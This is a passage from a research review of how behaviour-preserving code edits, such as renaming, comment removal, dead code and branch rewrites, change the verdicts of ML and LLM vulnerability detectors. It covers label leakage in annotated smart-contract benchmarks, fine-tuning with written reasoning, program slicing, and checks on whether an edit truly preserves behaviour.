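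|---|---|---|
| Original function only | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Majority vote, ties count as safe | 51.4 | 48.1 |
| Average probability | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Weighted verdicts | 52.3 | 54.3 |
| Weighted probabilities | 52.1 | 59.2 |

All the combinations did worse than the original verdict alone, and most did worse than calling every function safe, which scores 54%. The best one averaged VulBERTa and PLBART on the original, unedited functions and scored 62.5%, still below VulBERTa alone.

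These results fit the suspicion about mismatched verdicts. If each edit had lowered the score by only a point or two, as in Risse and Böhme's experiment, a majority vote should have stayed near 63%. Verdicts unrelated to the function would score about 51% for VulBERTa and 50% for PLBART. The weighted sum's result is also odd, because giving every edited copy a weight of zero would have recovered VulBERTa's original 64.7%. The experiment therefore does not show whether voting over correctly matched copies would help.

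### Ways to check an edit

Compiling the edited code is the easiest check. It would catch the undeclared loop counter and, usually, the half-renamed assembly function, but not the endless `while` loop. It also works only if the original code compiled. Devign contains single functions without the types and declarations they depend on. Clang can parse these functions, but they already use many undeclared names, so one more undeclared `i` does not stand out.

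Running the program is a stronger check. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines an edit as behaviour-preserving if, on every possible input, both versions return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same visible effects, and either both halt or both run forever. Nobody can try every input, so in practice the paper accepts an edit if every test in the project's test suite has the same outcome before and after.

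*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) uses automatically generated edits and first tests them on programming-contest programs, which run on their own and have outputs that are easy to compare. These tests do not cover each program the edits are later applied to, and contest programs may lack features that make edits change behaviour, such as assembly code.

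Ordinary tests also rarely trigger a security flaw, so they can pass even if the edit has removed it. After rebuilding the edited program and running its tests, *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* therefore replays an input known to crash the original. If any step fails, the agent that made the edit receives the error messages and tries again. The replay confirms that one input still triggers the flaw, but it does not rule out a new flaw elsewhere, and it cannot be used on safe code, which has no crashing input. The paper lists edits that preserve behaviour by construction as an open problem.

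Another approach is to compare the structure of the two programs. *Impact of Code Transformation on Detection of Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2024) uses control-flow graphs, which show the order in which parts of a program can run, to support a claim of equivalence. In its example, a loop that always stops after one pass has the same graph as an `if` statement. But the graph does not capture values. If an edit changed `>=` to `>` in the repaired `print_badge`, the graph would stay the same, but a 16-character name would overflow the buffer by one byte. The method can also reject an edit that preserves behaviour, since dead code may add a branch to the graph.

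Human reviewers can notice any of these errors, but they get tired and check only a sample. *Effective Analysis of C Programs by Rewriting Variability* (2017) compared original and rewritten C files side by side and acknowledged that this "leaves space for human error". For larger files, the team could not establish that the whole file behaved the same after rewriting, and checked only the functions involved in the bug.

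Reviewing a random sample can also miss errors. If an edit breaks 5% of the functions it touches, a reviewer who reads 20 random results has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no broken functions. One of the 16 accepted edits removes line breaks, which is harmless in most functions. But a C comment that starts with `//` runs to the end of the line, so removing the line break makes the code after it part of the comment, unless the script handles such comments separately.

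Researchers can test edits to names, comments and layout more strictly by compiling both versions with the same settings and comparing the machine code. If it is identical, the programs behave the same on every input, including those that trigger the flaw. Most edits to a program's structure cannot be checked this way, because the compiler may produce different instructions even when the edit preserves behaviour.

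### Flawed code and undefined behaviour

The C standard does not specify what a program does after certain errors, such as writing outside an array, so the program may crash, continue or do anything else. This is called undefined behaviour. `print_badge` reaches it at `strcpy` when the name has 16 or more characters. "The same behaviour on every input" therefore has no clear meaning for exactly the inputs that make the function vulnerable.

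People who prove compilers correct have had to deal with this. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) writes B(P) for the set of a program's possible behaviours, which are to finish in some final state, to run forever, or to "go wrong". The strongest form of preservation is B(P₁) = B(P₂). A weaker form applies only to programs that cannot go wrong:

if wrong ∉ B(P₁), then B(P₁) ⊇ B(P₂).

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. According to *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023), the proof requires the compiled program to match the original step by step, but places no constraint on what the compiled program does after the original reaches undefined behaviour.

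This standard is too weak for testing vulnerability verdicts because it allows an edit to repair the flaw. The repaired `print_badge` behaves the same as the original for names of up to 15 characters. The original has no defined behaviour for longer names, so the standard allows the repaired version to return early. A compiler could correctly make this change, but the right verdict would go from vulnerable to safe.

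A suitable definition needs two conditions. Let U(P) be the set of inputs on which P reaches undefined behaviour, and t(P) the edited program. Then an edit preserves both the behaviour and this kind of flaw if

- t(P) gives the same result as P on every input outside U(P), and
- U(t(P)) = U(P).

A project's tests mostly check the first condition. Replaying a crash checks the second for only one input, and the result can be misleading. The damage from an overflow depends on what the compiler has placed next to `buf` in memory, and adding an unused variable can change this. The old input may then no longer crash the program, although the flaw is still there.

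Meeting both conditions is not enough for flaws that do not involve undefined behaviour. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe compiler optimisations that preserve what a program computes but break a security guarantee in its source code. Xu, Lu and colleagues, in *Silent Bugs Matter*, give the example of a function that overwrites a secret with zeros just before it returns. Nothing reads the zeros afterwards, so a compiler may delete the step. The program's output stays the same, but the secret remains in memory, where another flaw could expose it. Removing unused code, an edit included in three of Hort and colleagues' 28 publications, could introduce the same flaw into the source code.

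## Smart contracts with comments removed and identifiers renamed

Removing comments does not change what a program does, but it can make a before-and-after comparison misleading if the comments marked where the flaw was. This probably explains most of the 99.5% fall in F1 that Alves and Henriques (2026), in the Portuguese-language paper *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes*, measured after removing the comments from smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, usually to hold or move digital money. Developers commonly write them in a language called Solidity and publish the source code, but they normally cannot change a contract after deploying it, so an attacker who finds a flaw may be able to take the money.

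### Four versions of each contract

The contracts came from SmartBugs Curated, a collection of 143 Solidity contracts with 207 labelled vulnerabilities. Alves and Henriques chose it because its labels give the exact line of each flaw and most contracts are short enough to fit in one prompt.

The SmartBugs project puts those labels in the contracts themselves, as comments. A comment at the top of the file lists the numbers of the vulnerable lines, and another directly above each of those lines names the type of flaw. This contract, written here as an illustration, follows the same format:

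```solidity
/*
 * @source: -
 * @author: -
 * @vulnerable_at_lines: 14
 */
pragma solidity ^0.4.24;

contract PiggyBank {
    mapping(address => uint) savings;
    function deposit() public payable { savings[msg.sender] += msg.value; }
    function withdraw() public {
        uint amount = savings[msg.sender];
        // <yes> <report> REENTRANCY
        require(msg.sender.call.value(amount)());
        savings[msg.sender] = 0;
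    }
}
```

Line 14 sends the money before line 15 sets the saver's balance to zero. If the recipient is a contract, its code runs when the money arrives and can call `withdraw` again while the old balance is still on record. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. A model can find the flaw without understanding any of this, because line 4 gives its line number and line 13 gives its type.

In the example SmartBugs uses to explain the format, even the source line hints that the contract's flaw is its reliance on a timestamp, because the line is a web address containing `timestamp_dependence`.

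Alves and Henriques tested each contract in four versions: the original, one without comments, one with new names, and one with both edits. Their script for removing comments also deletes the SmartBugs annotations, but it keeps every line break, so each line of code keeps its number. The renaming script replaces the names of variables, functions and contracts with `x001`, `x002` and so on. With both edits, `withdraw` becomes:

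```solidity
    function x004() public {
        uint x005 = x002[msg.sender];

        require(msg.sender.call.value(x005)());
        x002[msg.sender] = 0;
    }
```

Renaming a public function leaves the flaw unchanged but changes how other programs call the function, because callers on Ethereum identify a function by a code computed from its name and parameter types.

Alves and Henriques tested Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on an ordinary graphics card, and three much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the full experiment would have cost over $2,000 with models like these. They gave every model the same prompt, which lists ten categories of flaw and asks for the type, line number and a short description of each vulnerability. They set the temperature to zero, ran everything three times and averaged the results.

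A reported flaw counted as correct only if its category and line both matched the label exactly. An answer that named the right flaw but was one line off therefore counted as both a false alarm and a miss. The F1 scores measure how well the models located flaws and cannot be converted into flip rates.

| F1 | Original | Renamed | Comments removed | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.684 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
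| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Removing comments lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 99.5%, from 0.757 to 0.004. The same edit lowered the other three models' scores by between 89.2% and 98.4%.

### Label leakage

Label leakage means that the test material contains the correct answer, or a strong hint of it, which would be missing in real use. The original contracts are a clear case because the prompt asks for a vulnerability type and a line number, and the comments contain both. An auditor of a new contract has no such comments, so the scores on the original contracts overstate how well the models would do in practice.

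The ranking of the models is another sign of this. Llama 3.1 8B is by far the smallest of the four, but it had the highest score on the original contracts. Alves and Henriques suggest it may have depended more on cues in the text than Llama 3.3 70B did. The models were not simply copying the annotations, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 94.7% of the labelled flaws in the original contracts, but fewer than half of the flaws it reported matched a label.

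Alves and Henriques mention the annotations when they describe their script, but not when they interpret the fall. They correctly conclude that comments strongly influenced the diagnoses and that this doesn't prove the models cannot reason about code. But the result shows little about ordinary comments. A model makes a mistake if it trusts a comment saying "this is safe" in flawed code. If it reads "REENTRANCY" above a line and reports reentrancy there, its answer is right, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have found the flaw without the comment.

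They also describe the measured loss as a lower limit on how much the models depend on cues, because the edits leave other cues in place, such as calls to `call.value`. But the loss could equally overstate how much the models depend on ordinary cues, because the edits also removed an explicit answer.

Names can also give away the answer. *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Su et al., 2023) includes an example contract called `Unprotected`, with an owner-checking function called `Protected`. Replacing these names with `x001` and `x002` removes that hint.

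### Separating comments from names

With four versions, each edit can be tested twice, once on the original code and once on code that already has the other edit. If the edits worked independently, renaming would lower the score by a similar amount with and without comments.

| Change in F1 | Renaming, comments present | Renaming, comments already removed | Removing comments, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
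| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.073 | 0.000 | −0.753 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.094 | −0.001 | −0.320 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.038 | +0.009 | −0.463 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.191 | −0.005 | −0.622 |

Comments clearly mattered more than names. But the middle column doesn't show that names stop mattering once the comments are gone, because a score of 0.004 could hardly fall any further. The first column is also a poor measure of the effect of names, because the annotations still revealed the answer after renaming.

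Much of the fall after comment removal came from the models miscounting lines. They often gave the number of a blank line or a line near the flaw. In the original contracts they could copy the number from the comment at the top, but without it they had to count lines, which language models do badly. Alves and Henriques therefore repeated the tests on the three edited versions with a number in front of every line.

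| F1 with numbered lines | Renamed | Comments removed | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.410 | 0.196 | 0.175 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.731 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.553 | 0.410 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.665 | 0.338 | 0.274 |

These scores are far enough from zero to compare. The first and last columns differ only in comments, and removing them lowered F1 by 30% for GPT-OSS-120B and by 57% to 63% for the others. The effect of comments, including annotations, is therefore still large but well below 99.5%. The last two columns differ only in names, and renaming lowered F1 by 0.016 to 0.064, a small effect that did not show in the unnumbered scores.

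Alves and Henriques calculate that numbering recovered 50.5% of the loss, and they attribute the rest to dependence on textual cues. This split is unreliable because they compare numbered edited contracts with unnumbered originals. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.731 on renamed contracts with numbers and 0.326 on the originals without them. It would probably have scored well above 0.326 on numbered originals too, which would make its loss from removing comments larger.

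Numbering the lines did not always help, and it lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B on renamed contracts from 0.684 to 0.410. This may be because the annotation is one line above the flaw, so a model that reports the annotation's line number is off by one.

SmartBugs Curated has been public since 2020, so the models may also have seen the contracts and their labels in training, which Alves and Henriques could not rule out. A model that had memorised a contract might recognise it more easily in its original form than after an edit, which would add to the measured effect of both edits.

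### A version with neutral comments

Removing all comments takes away the annotations and the developers' own explanations, and it also shortens the text. To isolate the effect of the annotations, a further version could replace each one with a neutral comment of the same length and keep the developers' comments. For example, `// <yes> <report> REENTRANCY` could become `// see notes in project file`, which also has 28 characters. Neutral comments would also have to appear above some lines without flaws, or their position would still mark the flaw. The list of line numbers at the top would need a neutral replacement too.

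If scores fell as far with neutral comments as with no comments, the annotations would account for the whole effect. If they fell less, the rest of the effect would come from the developers' comments or the length of the text. All versions, including the original, should have numbered lines so that line-counting errors do not hide the differences.

Contracts with false comments would instead test whether a model believes a comment over the code. Alves and Henriques tried comments that called vulnerable code safe, and the answers changed noticeably. They published no figures because a proper test would need to vary the comments' wording, position and strength, as well as the assumptions about the attacker.

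### Other tests of renaming and comments

Other studies have found much smaller effects. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, renamed the variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, a set of more than 2,000 Java test programs. They published results for the ten best of 22 models. F1 changed by between −0.06 and +0.01 across those ten, and the F1 of GPT-5, the best model, fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

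Some of this stability means little because GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.54 on the original programs, so it flagged almost everything, and it did the same after renaming. GPT-4o was slightly more selective at first, with a precision of 0.59. After renaming, its precision fell to 0.53 and its recall from 1.00 to 0.99, which made it about as indiscriminate as GPT-4o-mini. The results for GPT-5 and o3-mini are more informative because these models had precisions of about 0.8. The F1 of o3-mini did not change.

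*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* is the closest comparison, because it also used SmartBugs contracts and tested renaming and comment deletion separately. It covered 128 contracts and 15 models, and counted a detection as correct if the model named the right type of flaw, even if it got the line wrong. The table gives results for three of the models.

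| Share of contracts with the right type | Original | Renamed | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Deleting comments raised the score for two models and lowered it for one. The largest change, 0.07, corresponds to about nine contracts. These results do not support the idea that models fail on contracts without comments. If the original contracts still carried their annotations, these models could evidently name most flaws without them. Otherwise, the experiment measured only the effect of ordinary comments.

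In the same study, across all 15 models and twelve edits to the SmartBugs contracts, 10.7% of detections went from right to wrong and 8.1% from wrong to right. The success rate fell by only 2.6 points, although 18.8% of the results changed. The twelve edits include drastic ones, such as rewriting parts of a contract in assembly, so the 18.8% is not an estimate for renaming alone. Run-to-run variation may also account for some of the changes. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on each of 50 SmartBugs contracts, at a temperature of 0.7, only 29 contracts received the same result every time.

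Chen and colleagues also examined why GPT-4 raised false alarms on SmartBugs contracts, and attributed only 11 of 375 to comments. In one example, a developer had commented out an unsafe line and written a safe one below it, and the model could still report the old line as a flaw. The count of 11 does not measure leakage, because an annotation that gives away a real flaw leads to a correct detection, not a false alarm.

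In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the opposite edit, adding ordinary comments to 341 contracts that attackers had exploited in real incidents, to see whether this would hinder automated scanning. AI agents with analysis tools then explained the cause of each flaw, and another model compared their reports with a hidden record. The share of fully correct explanations fell from 32.0% to 29.0% for GLM 5.2 and from 28.2% to 24.6% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 14.4% to 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. With one run per contract, changes of this size could easily be chance. They are closer to the loss of about a point or less that Risse and Böhme measured when they deleted comments from C functions than to the collapse on the annotated contracts.

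## Newer fine-tuned models, with and without written reasoning

Researchers now also fine-tune general language models at least thirty times as large as the older detectors that Risse and Böhme tested. These models can write an explanation before the verdict, so researchers can train them on written reasoning as well as on labels. Huang and colleagues' TrapEval study compared the two kinds of training. Models trained on reasoning were much steadier under trivial edits, but they missed more flaws and were still poor at telling flawed code from repaired code.

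### Two training methods and two kinds of safe code

Huang and colleagues merged C and C++ functions from three public collections, DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEFixes, and built two data sets that share almost 25,000 vulnerable functions. V2P adds 19,418 repaired versions of those functions, and V2N adds the same number of unrelated safe functions. Any difference between the scores on the two sets therefore comes from their safe functions.

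They fine-tuned five models of about seven to eight billion parameters, each four times, once for each combination of two data sets and two training methods. One method trained the model to give only a verdict, and the other trained it to write its reasons first. All the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them.

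An advanced model such as GPT-5.4 wrote the reasons for the training data from the code, the dataset's label, the CWE class, the project's name and the developer's commit message. Each explanation therefore supports its label, even if the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues chose the three collections partly because more than half of the labels in each are accurate, but some of the training explanations probably follow inaccurate labels and describe a flaw that does not exist.

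The table shows results on unedited code for models trained and tested on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. "False alarms" is the share of patched functions that the model called vulnerable.

| % | Recall, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | F1, verdict only | Recall, with reasoning | False alarms, with reasoning | F1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 54.3 |
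| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 73.5 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 56.7 | 45.8 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 55.6 |

Training with reasoning lowered recall for all five models, by 4 to 27 points, and reduced false alarms for every model except DeepSeek-Coder. The models did not become better at separating flawed functions from their repaired versions. With reasoning, they flagged the flawed versions 3 to 7 points more often than the repaired ones, compared with 5 to 11 points without it.

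The published rates imply that about 57% of the test functions are vulnerable. A detector that flagged every function would therefore have an F1 of about 73%, higher than any score in the table.

Distinguishing vulnerable functions from unrelated safe code was much easier. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached 81.3% accuracy when trained and tested on this task. The version with reasoning reached 66.4%, because it caught fewer of the vulnerable functions (61%, compared with 84%) and raised slightly more false alarms (27%, compared with 23%). When Huang and colleagues tested the model without reasoning on vulnerable-patched pairs, it flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the patched ones. Its F1 was 72.7%, about what it would have scored by flagging every function.

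Qwen3-8B could already write out its reasoning before fine-tuning. In that state, its F1 on the pairs was 38.4%, compared with 54.3% after fine-tuning with reasoning. Most of this gain came from flagging more functions as vulnerable. The untuned model flagged 28% of flawed functions and 25% of repaired ones, while the tuned model flagged 49% and 43%.

*LLMxCPG* also fine-tunes a detector and reports a similar result for reasoning. Training the detector on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3 gave about the same accuracy as training it on verdicts alone. The paper attributes this to the quantity and quality of its training examples, and notes that a successful transfer of reasoning between other models took 800,000 examples.

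### Seven copies of every test function

For the robustness test, Huang and colleagues used the seven trivial edits from SecLLMHolmes, among them random names, dead code and extra line breaks.

The researchers made seven copies of each test function, each with a different edit. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most run-to-run variation. They scored all the copies together, so the result does not separate the effect of a new name from that of a blank line.

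Models trained without reasoning lost between 3.86 and 7.21 points of F1 on the edited code, while those trained with reasoning lost at most about 1.12 points.

An earlier version of the paper breaks the scores down by type of flaw, which helps explain the larger losses. The next table shows the scores for pairs labelled CWE-476, in which a program tries to use a null pointer. The first figure in each cell is for the original functions and the second is for the edited copies.

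| % | Flawed functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.6 → 79.9 | 95.5 → 80.5 | 50.3 → 49.5 | 65.9 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7 → 72.9 | 96.6 → 74.6 | 50.3 → 49.0 | 66.2 → 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5 → 74.8 | 95.5 → 74.3 | 51.4 → 51.2 | 67.0 → 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 93.2 → 74.4 | 89.6 → 70.5 | 53.9 → 53.0 | 68.0 → 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 85.1 → 68.5 | 80.6 → 64.4 | 53.9 → 52.7 | 66.0 → 60.2 |

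The edits changed many verdicts from vulnerable to safe, about equally for flawed and repaired functions. At least 22% of Qwen2.5-Coder's verdicts on edited copies must differ from its verdicts on the originals, although its accuracy fell by little more than one point. Huang and colleagues interpret falls in F1 after such edits as a sign that the models rely on token patterns. The changed verdicts support that interpretation, but the size of the fall in F1 mostly reflects how many fewer functions the model flagged. On a balanced test set, a model that ignored the code and flagged a fraction p of functions would have an F1 of 2p / (1 + 2p). Cutting p from 97% to 74% would lower its F1 by about six points, compared with the 7.5 points that Qwen2.5-Coder lost.

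The small drop in F1 for the models trained with reasoning calls for the same caution, because a model that flags about half of all functions more or less at random also keeps its F1 when someone renames a parameter. These models were close to flagging at random on the pairs. Qwen3-8B's steady results on unrelated safe code are better evidence of robustness, since it was right about two thirds of the time there and its accuracy had room to fall.

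### The size of the patch

A detector that relies on surface features should find it easier to tell a function from its repaired version when the two texts differ a lot. To test this, Huang and colleagues retrained the models on complete pairs and sorted the test pairs by CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines matching runs of tokens, matching syntax trees and matching data flow. A score near 1 means a small patch. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, where guessing would give 50%:

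| CodeBLEU of the pair | Verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 57.4% | 51.8% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 57.8% | 53.9% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 60.7% | 54.8% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 64.1% | 55.8% |

Without reasoning, all five models did slightly better on larger patches. The rank correlations between similarity and detection were statistically significant but very small, between −0.03 and −0.07. With reasoning, none of the correlations differed significantly from zero.

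Huang and colleagues warn against concluding that reasoning stops a model from depending on patch size. The models trained with reasoning had low recall, which kept their F1 near 50% for patches of every size. That is close to the bottom of the score's useful range, so patch size had little room to affect it (a floor effect). The difference between the two training methods was also significant for only some of the five models.

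The correlation without reasoning has another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-line patch is harder to judge, even for a human expert. A larger patch can also contain more real evidence that the flaw is gone, such as a new check and a new error path. Even a detector that understood the code would therefore show some dependence on patch size.

Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-plus compare the reasoning behind each wrong verdict with the reference explanation and sort the errors into eight categories. In one setting, 32.0% of Qwen2.5-Coder's false alarms came from misreading which code runs and in what order, and 17.7% came from wrong beliefs about library functions. Among its missed flaws, the shares were only 6.1% and 5.2%. Misses more often involved applying the wrong definition of a flaw, or overlooking problems with concurrency and object lifetimes. A model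 that misreads which lines can run seems especially likely to be misled by dead code, but Huang and colleagues did not compare reasoning before and after an edit, and they relied on a single model to categorise the errors.

### Branches, comparisons and loops

The seven edits add text or change names and leave the original statements in place. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* used edits that change a program's structure. This function, written here as an illustration, is a suitable target:

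```c
int sum_row(const int *row, int n) {
    int copy[8];
    int total = 0;
    if (n > 0) {
        for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
            copy[i] = row[i];
            total += copy[i];
        }
    } else {
        total = -1;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The array `copy` holds eight numbers, but the loop writes `n` of them, so a longer row overflows it. Negating the branch condition swaps the two blocks:

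```c
    if (!(n > 0)) {
        total = -1;
    } else {
        for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
            copy[i] = row[i];
            total += copy[i];
        }
    }
```

Reversing the comparison changes one line:

```c
    if (0 < n) {
```

Converting the loop spreads its three parts over several lines:

```c
        int i = 0;
        while (i < n) {
            copy[i] = row[i];
            total += copy[i];
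            i++;
        }
```

A row of nine numbers still overflows the array in every version. The loop contains no `continue`, so moving `i++` to the end is safe. The fourth edit splits a compound condition, turning `if (a && b)` into an `if (b)` inside an `if (a)`.

The researchers applied each edit everywhere it fitted, one place at a time, so a function with five suitable loops produced five copies, each with one loop converted. This turned 23,144 test functions into 48,182 edited ones.

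Negating a branch lowered performance by 15.8% on average across the models, while splitting a condition lowered it by 1.3%. Reversing comparisons and converting loops had effects between these two. UniXcoder's performance fell by 0.1% on average over the four edits.

The study does not state whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but points are more likely. Elsewhere it describes a fall from an average of 74.4% to 68.5% as "about 5.9%", which is the difference in points, whereas the relative fall would be 7.9%. If the same convention holds here, branch negation would lower a detector's balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, from about 75% to about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

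The study's explanation is that negation moves blocks of code, so lines that depend on each other end up further apart. Two other causes could contribute. First, the smaller detectors read only 512 tokens. The study found that in 1,473 of 5,480 vulnerable-patched pairs (27%), the two versions look identical to such a detector because they differ only past that limit. Swapping two long blocks can also push a flaw past the limit, leaving the detector no flaw to find. Second, a function with many branches enters the edited test set many times, and it may be harder to judge than the average function even before any edit. The drop would include this difference if the study compared the edited copies with the whole original test set.

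Neither cause explains why UniXcoder was an exception, since it has the same 512-token limit. Its balanced accuracy on the original functions was 74.6%, so the edits could have lowered it. The study attributes UniXcoder's steadiness to contrastive training, but that training did not keep it steady under Risse and Böhme's edits.

The study also tested changes to layout and names. PDBERT, a detector trained on code with its line breaks, lost about 6.9% when the researchers removed them from the test code. That is far more than the average loss from splitting a condition, although a compiler ignores the first change completely. Masking variables, parameters and strings as `VAR0`, `PARAM0` and `STRING0` lowered balanced accuracy by only 1% on average, but false alarms fell and missed flaws rose. The verdicts therefore shifted towards safe, as they did in TrapEval, and the average hid part of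 the movement. (Masking a string can change what a program prints, so this edit does not strictly preserve behaviour.)

Structural changes also affect current agents. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, one type of rewrite replaces a chain of branches with a lookup table. Across all agents and rewrites, the mean success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. The agent that rewrites the code does not know where the flaw is, so it cannot hide it on purpose. Some rewrites made the flaw easier to find.

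### Does slicing remove the edits?

If irrelevant text misleads a detector, one remedy is to remove that text first. *LLMxCPG* does this in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters reads the code and writes a search query for Joern, a program-analysis tool. The query describes a path along which a flaw might arise, for example from an input to an unchecked copy.
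2. Joern finds the path, the variables that interact with it and the code that affects either of them. Together these form a slice, which on PrimeVul is about a third as long as the original code.
3. A second fine-tuned model, based on QwQ-32B-Preview, judges the slice. It outputs a probability, and anything above a threshold chosen separately for each data set counts as vulnerable.

The paper reports that on PrimeVul the edits lowered precision and raised recall. This is true of only one of the four. The test set had 40 flawed and 40 safe functions, so the published rates convert into counts:

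| PrimeVul | Flawed functions flagged (of 40) | Safe functions flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or comments removed | 18 | 0 |
| Random parameter names | 19 | 0 |
| Code that never runs | 13 | 0 |
| Code moved into a separate function | 27 | 13 |

Dead code left precision at 100% and lowered recall from 45% to 32.5%. Only moving the code into a separate function produced the reported pattern. The detector then answered "vulnerable" more often, both correctly and incorrectly, though the paper describes it as becoming more conservative.

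On SVEN, a set of real security fixes that the developers did not use for training, dead code had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Recall fell from 95% to 63%, and the published precision implies that the false-alarm rate fell from about 75% to 37%. At least a third of the verdicts must have changed, while accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.2%.

These results do not show whether slicing protects a detector, because the developers edited the slices after cutting them. The slicer therefore could not remove the dead code, and the test measures only how the second model reacts to an edited slice.

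If the edits were made before slicing, whether they survived would depend on the edit. The slicer would discard comments, and probably dead code unrelated to the suspicious path. It might keep the dead block in `print_badge`, `if (0) { if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return; }`, because the `return` makes the block look like a condition that decides whether the program reaches `strcpy`. To drop the block, a slicer would have to work out that the condition is always false. Random names would remain, because a slice keeps the names of its variables.

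An edit could also change which slice the tool extracts, because the model that writes the query reads the unsliced code. Security experts examined 25 cases with a wrong final verdict. In 40% of them the query targeted the wrong type of flaw, and in another 32% it targeted the right type but missed necessary context. If a misleading function name led the first model to target the wrong flaw, the slice passed to the second model might omit the relevant lines.

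Slicing helps the detector on ordinary code, as its accuracy on PrimeVul fell from 72.5% to 48.8% when it was given whole functions. But the developers had trained it on slices, so whole functions were unfamiliar input, and the comparison is weak evidence about edits. A direct test would edit the full function, slice both versions, and compare the slices before comparing the verdicts. If the two slices were identical and the verdict still changed, the edit could not be the cause.

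## Whether the explanation survives the edit

A model can keep its verdict after an edit but change its reason. It might call `print_badge` vulnerable because of the unchecked `strcpy`, and then call a renamed copy vulnerable because `id / 10` could divide by zero, which is impossible. A developer who trusted the second explanation would repair the wrong line. SecLLMHolmes counted lost explanations on short programs with models from 2023. *Beyond True or False* also counted them, using ten models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

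### Right verdicts with wrong causes

The team first tested the models on unedited code with real, published flaws. In 725 (30.3%) of the 2,394 correct verdicts, the model gave the wrong cause. The share was 36.4% in an earlier version of the paper. The scoring does not cover explanations for correct "safe" verdicts, so if the 2,394 include any such verdicts, the share of wrong causes among correct "vulnerable" verdicts is higher than 30.3%.

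The researchers read 400 of the models' explanations by hand and sorted the errors into 12 types. Most came from misreading the code or drawing a bad inference from it. One type is treating a superficial feature of the code as the cause of the flaw, the error that misleading names and dead code encourage.

The team used GPT-5 to compare the model's explanations with reference descriptions of the flaws and label each one MATCH or MISMATCH. For the real flaws, the references came from curated reports on the cause and the repair. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that 9% of the MISMATCH labels and 1.5% of the MATCH labels were wrong. Applying those rates to the 2,394 verdicts would lower the number with a wrong cause from 725 to about 685, or 29%, so GPT-5's errors hardly affect the baseline.

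### Reasoning F1

Reasoning F1 is an F1 score that counts a detected flaw only if the stated cause is also right. The team assigns each answer to a category as follows:

| Code | Verdict | Explanation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Vulnerable | Matches the real cause | True positive |
| Flawed | Vulnerable | Gives another cause | False negative |
| Flawed | Safe | Not graded | False negative |
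| Repaired | Safe | Not graded | True negative |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Judged a mismatch | False positive |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Recognises the repair, or does not allege the repaired flaw | True negative |

With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

reasoning F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

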